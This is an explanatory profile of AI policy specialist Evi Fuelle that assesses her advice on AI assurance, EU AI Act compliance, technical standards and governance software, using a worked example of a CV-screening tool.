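# Evi Fuelle on AI Assurance, Standards and EU AI Act Compliance

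## Evi Fuelle's career and the meaning of AI assurance

Evi Fuelle is an AI policy specialist who works on how companies can show that the AI systems they build or buy are safe and lawful. She is global AI policy lead at Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers, and a nonresident senior fellow at the GeoTech Center of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Before joining Scale AI, she was global policy director at Credo AI, which sells software for tracking AI systems and the rules that apply to them. Many of her public statements date from her time at Credo AI, and a good part of them concern the EU AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) calls it the first omnibus AI regulation worldwide.

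Some online biographies of Fuelle are out of date. OECD's *Evi Fuelle* and IAPP's *Evi Fuelle* (the IAPP is an association for privacy and AI governance professionals) still list her at Credo AI. Atlantic Council's *Evi Fuelle* and BBB National Programs' *Evi Fuelle*, a speaker page from a US nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, list her Scale AI post. Akanksha Ray is now Credo AI's director of global policy, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Akanksha Ray*.

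### From trade policy to AI policy

Fuelle earned a master's degree in EU policy studies at James Madison University in Virginia, in partnership with the European University Institute near Florence. Her first jobs were in trade. At the Trans-Atlantic Business Council, she worked to advance trade agreements between the United States and Europe. She then joined the committee at the US Department of Commerce that coordinates how federal agencies promote exports.

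In 2015 she joined the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association that lobbies for large technology companies. She worked on cybersecurity and privacy there, and launched the association's first working group on AI. She stayed until 2019, when she became an adviser on digital economy policy at the EU's Delegation to the United States, in effect the EU's embassy in Washington. According to the Atlantic Council, she supported DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department, on policies including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the EU–US Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data across the Atlantic.

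Fuelle was at the Delegation when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so she saw the proposal and the early negotiations from inside an EU institution. But she supported work on the Act from Washington rather than drafting it. She left in 2022 and was already at Credo AI when the EU's legislators agreed on the text in December 2023.

She is also a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, where the OECD classes her as a business member. Navrina Singh, Credo AI's founder and chief executive, has also served in the group. Outside her job, Fuelle founded Café Transatlantique, a network of more than 100 women in transatlantic technology policy.

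### What her employers sell

Credo AI started in 2020 and sells AI governance software that lets a company list its AI systems, link each one to the relevant rules and controls, and store the evidence of compliance. The platform includes "Policy Packs", which Credo AI describes as technical requirements that translate high-level concepts into checklists of steps. Its customers include banks, insurers and healthcare companies. A new law that demands documentation gives them another reason to buy the software. When it announced its European expansion, Credo AI itself cited the coming AI Act and the expectation that it would shape AI worldwide, much as the EU's data protection regulation had shaped privacy.

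Fuelle told the Responsible AI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024) that at Credo AI she brought findings from researchers and customers to policymakers, to show them "what works and what doesn't", and that her team explained policymakers' worries to customers. This work gave her practical knowledge that few legislators have, but it also meant she was advising on rules her employer stood to gain from.

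Scale AI's interest is different. Mandatory testing would probably bring it customers, while moving testing into government might take some away. The company built its business on labelled data and human feedback, which developers use to train models, and it also evaluates models and sells AI applications to companies and governments. Meta, which develops large AI models, bought a 49% stake in June 2025. Scale AI has worked with the US Department of Defense on testing and evaluating models. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists paper, counts this collaboration among the promising ones, but argues that the department should move beyond vendor-led tests and run its own.

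Scale AI's vacancy notice, *AI Policy Lead*, makes it fairly plain how the company sees policy work. The post is in Washington and deals with Congress, the administration, trade associations and standards bodies. The company wants a candidate with "the ability to connect business objectives to policy wins". Nothing ties the notice to Fuelle's own position, and the description would fit most corporate policy jobs, but it is a fair reminder that such jobs are meant to serve business objectives.

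Her arguments may still be right, but when she recommends governance software or more testing, readers should look for support from people who sell neither.

### Assurance, through a tool that screens CVs

AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system or its developer meets stated requirements, and communicating that evidence to others. The term is familiar from accounting, where an outside accountant assures investors that a company's books are sound. In US policy, it came into wider use through the *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked the public 34 questions. Omaar (2023), in *Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability*, restates the agency's definition that providing assurance means giving "reliable evidence to external stakeholders" that AI systems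 are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". NTIA used the term again in its follow-up report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), under the heading "Earned Trust through AI System Assurance".

The definition requires the evidence to reach someone outside the developer, so a test result kept in the developer's files does not provide assurance. A system can also fit some of the definition's five adjectives but not others, since it may be effective but unlawful. NTIA also asked about tradeoffs among these goals.

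People in the field use the narrower terms loosely. When the host of a Lawfare podcast asked the researcher Elliot Jones to define a benchmark, an evaluation and an audit, Jones began by calling it "a slightly trickier question than it sounds". Suppose, for example, that a software company builds a tool that reads CVs and picks applicants to interview, and a bank buys it. Such tools are now an ordinary political concern. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut raised it in a report by News 12 Connecticut, speaking of résumés "screened by an AI model that eliminates certain candidates from employment".

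**Testing and evaluation** means running the tool on tasks and measuring what it does. The software company's engineers might feed it 1,000 old CVs, 500 from men and 500 from women. If the tool selects 200 of the men and 150 of the women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.75. The engineers might also submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, or compare the tool's choices with those of experienced recruiters. These tests produce numbers, primarily for the company's own use, but they don't establish whether a ratio of 0.75 is acceptable.

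**An audit** is a check against fixed criteria that ends in a finding. New York City's Local Law 144 requires one for automated hiring tools. Before an employer uses such a tool, an independent auditor must have calculated the ratios just described, by sex and by race or ethnicity, within the past year, using a method set by the city's rules. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. However, the city sets no minimum ratio. US federal guidelines from 1978 treated anything under 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, but a tool at 0.75 could still have a valid New York audit (the bank would remain exposed under discrimination law). Knowing that a tool has been audited is therefore of little use without knowing the criteria.

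An auditor can also examine the organisation instead of the product, as in certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To certify the software company, an auditor looks at how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. The bank may learn from the certificate that the company is well run, but not what the ratio is.

**Conformity assessment** is a legal procedure under the EU AI Act. Kaminski and Selbst explain that the Act builds on Europe's product safety regime and sorts AI systems into tiers of risk. Tools for selecting job applicants are in the high-risk tier, the strictest short of a ban. Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, criticised the exceptions to this classification as a way for dangerous systems to escape the rules. The exceptions would hardly help a tool that judges applicants from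 their CVs, because that is profiling, and a system that profiles individuals stays high-risk regardless.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the software company, as the "provider", will have to show that it meets a list of requirements before it sells the tool in the EU. It must identify and address foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9 of the Act), govern its training data properly (Article 10) and make sure that the system keeps logs (Article 12), among other duties. For a CV-screening tool the procedure runs roughly as follows:

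1. The company checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the tool's technical documentation, including the test results, against the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It checks that the way it designed the tool, and the way it plans to monitor the tool after sale, match that documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

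Under the Act, the provider of a hiring tool carries out every step itself, including the conformity assessment. An outside check comes later, if a national authority asks for the file. Notified bodies, which are independent organisations designated by EU countries, assess some other high-risk systems, chiefly certain biometric ones and products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval.

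This surprises many people, apparently including some who have to comply. Kai Zenner, who worked on the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, argues in Simmons & Simmons' *EU AI Act* that companies are paying for third-party conformity assessments and certifications they don't need, because the law is too vague for them to tell. He also thinks AI systems change too quickly for a product safety framework, since a company has to test its compliance again after each modification or new purpose. This is one insider's judgement, but it is easy to believe that a vague law leads to unnecessary certification. A bank that is unsure what the law requires of its supplier will ask for a certificate to be safe, which brings business to firms that sell assurance.

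A third-party assessment, done by a body that neither built nor bought the system, is meant to fix the obvious weakness of self-assessment. How well it does so depends on who chooses the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims about AI systems "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is an overstatement, since government institutes also test some of the most advanced models, but the criticism fits the CV tool. The software company runs the tests and carries out the conformity assessment. Even in New York, where the auditor is not allowed a financial stake in the tool or the employer, one of the firms involved usually pays the auditor's fee.

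Fuelle's two most recent employers deal with different parts of this process. Credo AI's software would hold the file: the entry for the tool, the articles of the Act that apply to it, the test results and the signed declaration. Scale AI's evaluation business is closer to the testing itself, on the model inside the tool. The file can be complete even if the testing is poor, and vice versa, so a judgment about one does not apply to the other.

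### The public record

Relatively few publications carry Fuelle's name. They include articles on Credo AI's website, among them a 2023 guide to the AI Act, and the 2024 interview. The interview had a friendly setting, since the Responsible AI Institute ran it in a series about its own members, which included Credo AI. The institute also offers conformity assessments and certifications. Fuelle's latest piece, written with a co-author, is *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?*, which the Atlantic Council published on 21 September 2026.

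She has regularly appeared on conference panels. At IAPP events in 2024 alone, she spoke in the UK on what companies preparing for the AI Act could learn from the EU's data protection regulation, and moderated a session on AI literacy. She also spoke in Washington, alongside Reva Schwartz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on putting NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) into practice. In 2025 she spoke on how companies can benchmark their AI governance programmes, and the IAPP also credits her with contributions to its 2025 report on the AI governance profession. These listings are good evidence of her subjects and the people she works alongside, but not of what she argued. The Atlantic Council also names outlets that have quoted her, including Bloomberg Law, Fast Company and Semafor, but her views can't be assessed without the quotations.

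Credo AI's own statements are more plentiful, but they can't be attributed to Fuelle. In November 2023 the company gave a written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings with experts, urging Congress to prioritize transparency, fund benchmarks and evaluations suited to each use, and set up "AI assurance sandboxes" and dedicated oversight. The statement is in Singh's name, though Fuelle was at Credo AI at the time and may have worked on it. Credo AI responded under its own name to a NIST consultation on AI standards, asking among other things for workshops to help smaller businesses understand the standards. Another colleague, Erick Aldana, spoke for the company about gaps in lending law in the Connecticut news report. Ray discusses more recent questions, such as the spread of AI laws among US states, in Credo AI's *AI Trust Talks*.

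## What she told companies about the EU AI Act

Fuelle advised companies to prepare for the EU AI Act before it bound them. In *What is the EU AI Act?*, Fuelle (2023) argued that governance processes, skills and technology take "time and effort" to put in place, and that companies "should be using this time to prepare". The text is a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) on Credo AI's website, which names her as author and her colleague Ehrik Aldana as a contributor. It appeared on 18 May 2023, a week after two committees of the European Parliament agreed on their changes to the draft law.

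A month earlier, in *How Businesses can Prepare for the EU AI Act*, Fuelle (2023) told companies to expect new duties for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. Both texts describe a law that was still under negotiation. Credo AI's later advice, such as a post from around early 2025 on the Act's first bans, has no named author, so it counts as the company's view.

### Why start before the law applies

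The Act's requirements give Fuelle's argument more support than she gave it in her couple of sentences. The provider of a high-risk AI system has to document how it developed the system, where the training data came from and how it tested the result. A company that kept no records when it chose its data will struggle to produce them two years later. If the system runs on another company's model, the provider also needs a written agreement with that supplier about information and technical access, which may take months to negotiate. Before any of this, the company has to find out which AI systems it has. Very little of this work depends on the law's exact wording, so a company could have begun in May 2023 with little risk of wasted effort.

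McKinsey's *The European Union AI Act* reports an early 2024 survey of 180 EU-based organisations, in which 71% of respondents called their AI risk governance less than mature. This supports Fuelle's premise that companies had work to do, although the respondents were rating themselves and McKinsey, as a consultancy, has an interest in such findings. The survey does not show how long that work takes, and Fuelle gave no estimate.

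She expected the legislators to settle the Act's text by December 2023, and they reached political agreement that month. She also warned that companies might have as little as six months to comply. This was right for the bans, which took effect on 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force, but the legislators allowed two years for most high-risk systems.

### What the legislators changed

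Some of the FAQ is out of date simply because the law moved on. These are the main changes since May 2023:

| Subject | Fuelle's FAQ | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban covers public authorities | Ban covers companies too |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | No mention | Ban since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI | Transparency and reporting duties "likely" | Duties for model providers since 2 August 2025 |
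| Minimal-risk systems | No duties | Company must support its staff's AI literacy |
| Maximum fine, banned uses | 6% of global revenue or €30 million | 7% or €35 million |
| Maximum fine, data rules for high-risk systems | 6% or €30 million | 3% or €15 million |
| Maximum fine, other high-risk duties and chatbot disclosure | 4% or €20 million | 3% or €15 million |

A large company's fine is capped at the higher of the two amounts. The final Act is therefore harsher than the draft on banned uses and milder on everything else in the FAQ's penalty table. Fuelle can't be faulted for this, since she called the law a draft and described the remaining stages, but the page is a poor guide for anyone who reads it today.

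### What the FAQ put loosely

Other differences are unrelated to later amendments. Fuelle names the same four levels of risk as the European Commission's *AI Act* web page (unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none), but she describes the lower levels inconsistently. In one list, she puts chatbots under limited risk and spam filters under minimal risk. In another, she merges limited and minimal risk and warns that such systems "may also need to undergo a conformity assessment" before sale. Her penalty table lists one duty for limited-risk systems, telling users that they are dealing with AI, and none for minimal-risk systems.

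The table is much closer to the law than the list is. Like the draft, the final Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A company that read only the list might have set aside money to assess a customer-service chatbot that needed only a notice.

Fuelle also wrote in the FAQ that companies could largely tell whether they were "in-scope" by asking whether their system was high-risk. This conflates whether the Act applies to a company with what it requires. As Credo AI later explained, the Act covers any company that places an AI system on the EU market or whose system's outputs are used in the EU, wherever the company is based. The level of risk then determines what the company has to do. A Canadian firm that sells a chatbot to French shops is covered even though its product is not high-risk. Fuelle evidently knew that the law applied beyond Europe, because she predicted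 that the chatbot rule would lead to disclosure on most websites and apps worldwide.

Her account of certificates matters more, since it could have cost companies real money. The first responsibility she lists is a certificate stating that a notified body has assessed the system. She wrote that a company's responsibilities "could" include this, depending on the level of risk, and for some systems they do. Someone selling a hiring tool would still have been likely to conclude that it needed an outside assessor. It did not need one under the Commission's 2021 draft, and it doesn't now. The rules for high-risk systems are as follows:

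- **Biometric systems**, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards (or the Commission's substitute for them). In that case the provider may choose to assess the system itself.
- **Systems in the other seven areas of Annex III**, the Act's list of high-risk uses, go through the provider's own assessment. These areas are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.
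- **AI in products that already have EU safety rules**, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the procedure in those rules. If they allow a manufacturer to assess its own product on the basis of standards, the manufacturer keeps that option, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering the AI Act's requirements.

Most of the FAQ's examples of high-risk uses, including exam scoring, credit scoring and CV screening, fall in the second group. Kai Zenner's complaint that companies pay for certifications they don't need is about this confusion, which the FAQ would not have cleared up.

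### A CV-screening tool at a company with €2 billion in revenue

Suppose that the software company from the earlier example has annual revenue of €2 billion and sells its CV-screening tool to banks in the EU. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to:

1. look for risks throughout the tool's life, such as the risk that it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and reduce them (Article 9);
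2. check its training and test data for gaps and bias (Article 10);
3. write the technical documentation and keep it up to date (Article 11);
4. design the tool to keep logs, to let a recruiter overrule it, and to be accurate and secure enough for its purpose (Articles 12, 14 and 15);
5. give the banks instructions that explain what the tool can and cannot do (Article 13);
6. run a quality management system (Article 17);
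7. complete the self-assessment procedure described earlier, up to registering the tool (Articles 43 and 47 to 49);
8. monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities (Articles 72 and 73).

Fuelle's penalty table includes nearly all of these duties, from risk management to monitoring after sale, and would have made a decent first checklist. She also lists in some detail what the technical documentation must contain. The banks have their own duties, which include having trained staff oversee the tool and telling applicants that it plays a part in the decision.

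Under the FAQ's figures, the company's maximum fine for breaching one of the eight duties is €80 million, because 4% of €2 billion is more than €20 million. For a breach of the data rules, the FAQ's higher rate of 6% raises the maximum to €120 million. Under the final Act, the maximum is €60 million for any of the eight, including data, because 3% of €2 billion is more than €15 million.

In both versions, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once revenue passes €500 million, so a large company's limit under the final Act is always three quarters of the corresponding limit in the FAQ. Small and medium-sized companies, which make up most companies in the EU, have a much lower limit, because the final Act uses the *lower* of the two amounts for them. A start-up with €2 million in revenue would have faced a maximum fine of €20 million under the FAQ's table, ten times its revenue. Its maximum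 is now €60,000. Since July 2026, "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category, have had the same protection for breaches of the high-risk duties.

These figures are upper limits, and national authorities are supposed to set fines in proportion to the breach. No authority can fine the company for breaching these duties yet, because the EU has postponed them.

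### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025, companies were asking for a delay, but a Commission spokesperson ruled one out: "There is no grace period. There is no pause," according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of changes to its digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators split off the AI part and rushed it through so that it would take effect before the August deadline. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records the final vote on 29 June 2026.

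The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. According to the preamble, the dates moved because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their national authorities.

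The Omnibus also affects systems already on the market. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that model without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later deadline lets more systems qualify. The software company could therefore launch its CV tool in November 2027, a month before the rules apply, and keep selling it for years. The exemption would be less useful if the company regularly redesigned the tool, because all the duties would apply after the first significant change.

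National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. The bans, the duties for general-purpose models and the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot already apply. If the software company added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, it would need to tell them now that they are talking to a chatbot, even though its screening tool has another year to comply.

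### Preparing early or waiting

The delay is the best argument against Fuelle's advice. A company that believed the Commission in July 2025 and worked towards August 2026 paid for compliance at least 16 months before it had to. A competitor that ignored the deadline lost nothing, and can now use the extra time to put an exempt product on the market. There is also a reasonable argument for waiting, because without standards a company has to guess how much testing or documentation is enough, and may have to redo the work. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft when the Omnibus passed, so that question was partly open too. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, cites several scholars who worry that the compliance burden could slow innovation.

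But the Omnibus changed the Act's dates far more than its duties. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU only bought time. If Raposo is right, this is bad news for companies that hoped for lighter rules, but fairly good news for those that prepared. The law still includes the requirements that their risk files, data checks and technical documentation address. Liberties, a civil liberties group, objects to the delay for the opposite reason. It sees the delay as a step backwards for people subject to high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. Whether a company tested early matters a good deal to an applicant whom a biased tool rejects in 2027, regardless of the deadline.

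The Omnibus even makes early work on bias easier. The software company may need data on applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its tool treats ethnic groups differently, but EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use it to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only where other data would not be enough. The European Union has now brought this permission forward, expressly so that providers can use it while they prepare.

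Fuelle's advice therefore holds up better for some tasks than for others. An inventory of systems, records of training data and tests for bias are useful under almost any version of the rules and hard to produce in a hurry. Outside certificates and documents that follow a particular template can wait. A CV-screening tool never needed the notified body's certificate that she put at the top of her list. The public record contains no signed comment from her on the delay.

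The new dates are also fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are not ready. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance and voluntary template for the plan providers need for monitoring their systems after sale. A company that waited for this document before starting work could have as little as three months left to comply.

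## Technical standards and governance software as a route to compliance

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias and to make their systems accurate, but it doesn't set a maximum for bias or a minimum for accuracy. Fuelle worked on this kind of gap at Credo AI, and in a July 2024 interview with the Responsible AI Institute she called defining "what good looks like" one of the biggest challenges the company had worked on since its founding. Her answer included helping customers adopt shared standards and building those standards into software. She wanted governance to be "non-brittle", so that a company could operate in several jurisdictions. She also argued that trust gives a company an advantage over its competitors.

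She had described the same problem three months earlier, at the IAPP conference in Washington. TechTarget's *Enterprise businesses use NIST AI RMF to guide AI use* (2024) reports her saying that companies came to Credo AI asking what good looked like for their own uses of AI. She pointed them to the NIST AI RMF, which she called "instrumental". She argued that many kinds of participants had helped develop it and that it suits uses as different as CV screening and fraud detection. She had been explaining the framework to companies since at least February 2023, weeks after NIST launched it, when she discussed it with NIST's Elham Tabassi in Credo AI's webinar *AI Risk Management 101* (2023).

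Her most concrete advice on the panel was to start with Govern 1.6, the part of the framework on listing an organisation's AI systems. She said that such inventories also appear in US rules for federal agencies and in the AI Act. Her claim about the Act is a bit loose, since it imposes no general duty to keep an inventory and mainly requires companies to register high-risk systems in an EU database. But the advice is sound, because a company can't reliably register those systems without knowing which AI systems it runs.

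### Three instruments with different legal force

In *Credo AI's Participation in IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2024*, her post about the panel, Fuelle (2024) counted both the NIST AI RMF and the White House AI Commitments as "technical standards". The commitments were voluntary promises by AI developers, and Ashley Casovan of the IAPP pointed out on the same panel that the framework isn't a formal standard. A company that hopes for legal protection needs to distinguish both from formal standards.

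| | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | NIST, a US agency | ISO and IEC, international standards bodies | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
| Subject | Managing AI risks | An organisation's AI management system | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
| Outside check | None required | Certification audit, if the organisation wants one | Depends on the type of system |
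| Effect under the AI Act | None | None by itself | Presumption of conformity, once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard |

The NIST AI RMF has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the CV-screening tool, the software company would decide who is responsible for it (govern), work out whom it could harm (map), test whether it selects men and women at different rates (measure), and fix, restrict or withdraw it (manage). NIST describes outcomes to aim for but sets no pass mark and issues no certificate.

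ISO/IEC 42001 follows the pattern of ISO 9001, the quality management standard. The law firm Freshfields notes that ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to set an AI policy, which the Act does not. The standard bans nothing itself and only requires a company to find out whether other rules ban what it does.

**Harmonised standards** translate the Act's requirements into technical specifications. Of the three, only harmonised standards have a defined legal effect under the Act, although they are voluntary.

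Fuelle's fullest signed text on the subject, *AI Standards Deep-Dive* (Gamboa, Fuelle and colleagues, 2024), was written with the Responsible AI Institute and is more careful than her post. It separates organisational standards from product-level ones. An organisational standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, might require the software company to put someone in charge of bias testing, while a product-level standard would set requirements for the CV tool itself. Gamboa, Fuelle and colleagues expected the EU's standards to be product-level, with clear requirements based on the Act's definition of risk.

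### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't enough

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives a presumption of conformity only after a set procedure. The Commission requests the standard, the European standards bodies write or adopt it, and the Commission checks it against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. An annex shows which clauses of the standard correspond to which legal requirements. If a company has the presumption, an authority that doubts its compliance with those requirements has to disprove it; otherwise, the company has to show that it complies.

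In January 2024, DLA Piper (2024), another law firm, still listed the presumption among the reasons to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, provided that the European bodies also adopted the standard and it was cited in the Official Journal. The European bodies can adopt an international standard in full, but the Commission decided that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

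Article 17 of the Act shows part of the mismatch. It requires a provider's quality management system to include a strategy for complying with the Act, a plan for monitoring the AI system after sale, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. An auditor could certify the software company's general AI management without checking whether the company knows which authority to report incidents to.

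Fuelle wrote in her post that companies could use the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 to "begin" the risk management the Act requires. *What Are AI Standards?* (Gamboa, 2024), a post to which she contributed, calls ISO/IEC 42001 a building block towards the EU's standards. This is fair, because all of these instruments involve managing risks and keeping documents. But neither post mentions that ISO/IEC 42001 certification gives no presumption of conformity, which a company ought to know before paying for it. By the time the longer article came out in June 2024, the Commission's AI Office had indicated that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

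### European standards in December 2026

The four authors expected companies to have the EU's standards by December 2025. Euronews (2025) reported in April that work on them would run into 2026. The first standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. During those three months, a company could follow the standard but gained no presumption of conformity by doing so.

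EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the two main standards bodies, exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The software company can use EN 18286 to show that its quality management system meets Article 17, which helps with the first step of its self-assessment. It still has to work out for itself whether the tool's data and accuracy are good enough. Fuelle's 2023 FAQ listed "harmonized standards applied in full" among the things a company might have to report, and the first such standard became available more than three years later.

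EN 18286 also sets requirements for the organisation that provides the system, which complicates the authors' prediction that the EU's standards would be about products, although their list of the ten areas did include quality management. The standards on data and accuracy would do more to settle "what good looks like", but even they may explain how to measure bias without setting a limit on it.

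In the post, Gamboa argues that standards suit a fast-moving technology because they are often easier to update than laws. But the first citation came almost three and a half years after the Commission's May 2023 request, while the EU amended the Act itself in about eight months. The comparison isn't quite fair, since writing a standard from nothing is harder than updating one, but quick revisions are not assured.

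Experts who join the committee through their national standards bodies write the standards, and Commission officials attend its meetings but don't draft. ANEC, a consumer organisation, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, so companies weren't the only ones involved (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). Even so, on 27 November the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable, because these committees settle much of what the law will require in practice.

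### How governance software turns a rule into work

Governance software is supposed to make all this manageable. Credo AI describes a product that would take the CV tool through roughly these steps:

1. **Register.** The software company enters the tool in a registry, with its purpose, its owner and the model it uses. Credo AI's registry also covers systems that a company buys from others.
2. **Assign a risk level.** The tool selects job applicants, so it goes into the Act's high-risk tier.
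3. **Attach controls.** A Policy Pack turns the Act's requirements into a checklist. Credo AI's library of risk scenarios and controls, which draws on work by NIST and the US research organisation MITRE, adds things that could go wrong and ways to prevent them. One scenario might be that the tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and the matching control might be to compare selection rates before each release.
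4. **Collect evidence.** The engineers run the comparison and attach the result, 40% for men and 30% for women. A manager reviews it.
5. **Report.** The company uses a template to produce a report for a bank or a regulator.

Fuelle's idea of governance that works across jurisdictions is most convincing here. The company can use the same selection rates for the "measure" function of the NIST AI RMF, for the EU's data checks and for a first look at how it would do in a New York audit, which saves it from running three separate investigations. It can't reuse the legal steps, though, because New York requires an independent auditor, while the EU lets the company assess the tool itself.

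The procedure has weak points. If an employee registers the CV tool as a "document search" tool, the software may put it in the minimal-risk tier and never require a bias test. A mistake in the checklist would be worse because it would affect every customer. Credo AI's page on the Act lists "registration of all use cases in the EU database" among a company's possible duties, which goes well beyond what the Act requires. The Policy Pack may have this right, but the page's error shows how easily a summary can misstate a law.

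Fuelle told the Responsible AI Institute that the library was the most extensive on the market, but did not say how many scenarios it held or what she had compared it with. In her post on the panel, she writes that implementation "takes time, and poses unique challenges", which is more plausible than her later claim that customers can "effortlessly" turn regulations into controls.

### Complete records of an unfair tool

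Suppose the control in step 3 is to measure selection rates by sex. The engineers find that the tool selects women at three quarters of the rate for men. When they upload this result, the software marks the control as complete, even though the disparity remains. Software of this kind can accurately record that a company followed a process without showing that the product is fair.

Gamboa, Fuelle and Shattuck (2023) gave a partial reply in *Credo AI’s Participation in IAPP Global AI Governance Conference*, where they recommended technical evaluations throughout a system's life as well as checklists. Using hiring as an example, they warned that an algorithm may look unbiased on its own but become biased once it takes in performance reviews that penalise behaviour more common in some groups. A company that follows their advice would test the CV tool again after the bank connects it to other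 systems. It could also write a stricter control, such as "no release if the ratio is below 0.8", and the software would then flag the problem.

Records are also valuable in themselves, because they would make it much easier for a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer to discover that the company knew about the 0.75 and sold the tool anyway.

But somebody has to choose the 0.8, and the software can't provide a basis for that choice. The June 2024 article concedes that the field still needed standards for measuring risk and for testing and evaluation. This admission from people promoting governance software is important because companies need those standards to judge whether their results are acceptable.

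It also weakens Fuelle's argument about trust. If a bank sees only a certificate and a tidy report, a supplier with a fair tool gains no advantage over one whose tool is unfair but well documented. The better product would earn more trust only if suppliers also disclosed the test results. Fuelle's signed texts include no figures on whether companies that use governance software end up with fairer or safer systems, or win more business.

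### Who gains from complicated rules

Credo AI stood to gain from the rules that Fuelle explained, and her articles were part of its sales effort. Her 2023 FAQ ends with an invitation to request a demo, and her post on the panel ends with one to contact the company's experts. Credo AI was a "foundational supporter" of the IAPP's AI governance work, so the conference was not a neutral venue. The company also advertises its ties to policymakers, including its staff's earlier jobs at the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce.

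All of this is a reason to check her advice, but much of it is sound. The NIST AI RMF is free, and Casovan, who was not selling governance software, also called such guides a good starting point. Fuelle and her colleagues also argued for standards that work across borders. If governments adopted them, companies would have fewer legal differences to track and so less reason to buy Credo AI's product. A vendor that only wanted complexity would be unlikely to argue for this, although common standards would also make its software easier to build and sell.

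The advice to buy a governance platform has less support than the advice to keep an inventory and test AI systems. A bank with hundreds of AI systems in a dozen countries would struggle without dedicated software, but a firm with three systems could follow the same five steps in a spreadsheet and might do better to spend the money on testing.

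## Independent testing and US AI policy

Fuelle's latest article is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are much harder to test than a CV-screening tool, which an engineer can check by comparing selection rates. A frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and look for security flaws, so a tester first has to decide which of its abilities matter.

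Fuelle wrote the article *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* with Ryan Pan. According to the Atlantic Council's summary, they argue that frontier AI "is exposing the limits of today's testing systems" and that the United States needs "a national AI assurance ecosystem". According to a second summary, on the article's own page, they also criticize how the country governs emerging risks.

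The summaries do not specify what "ecosystem" means. It could be a government laboratory, a market of private auditors, a body that accredits them, or some mixture, and the choice largely determines whether the tests would be independent.

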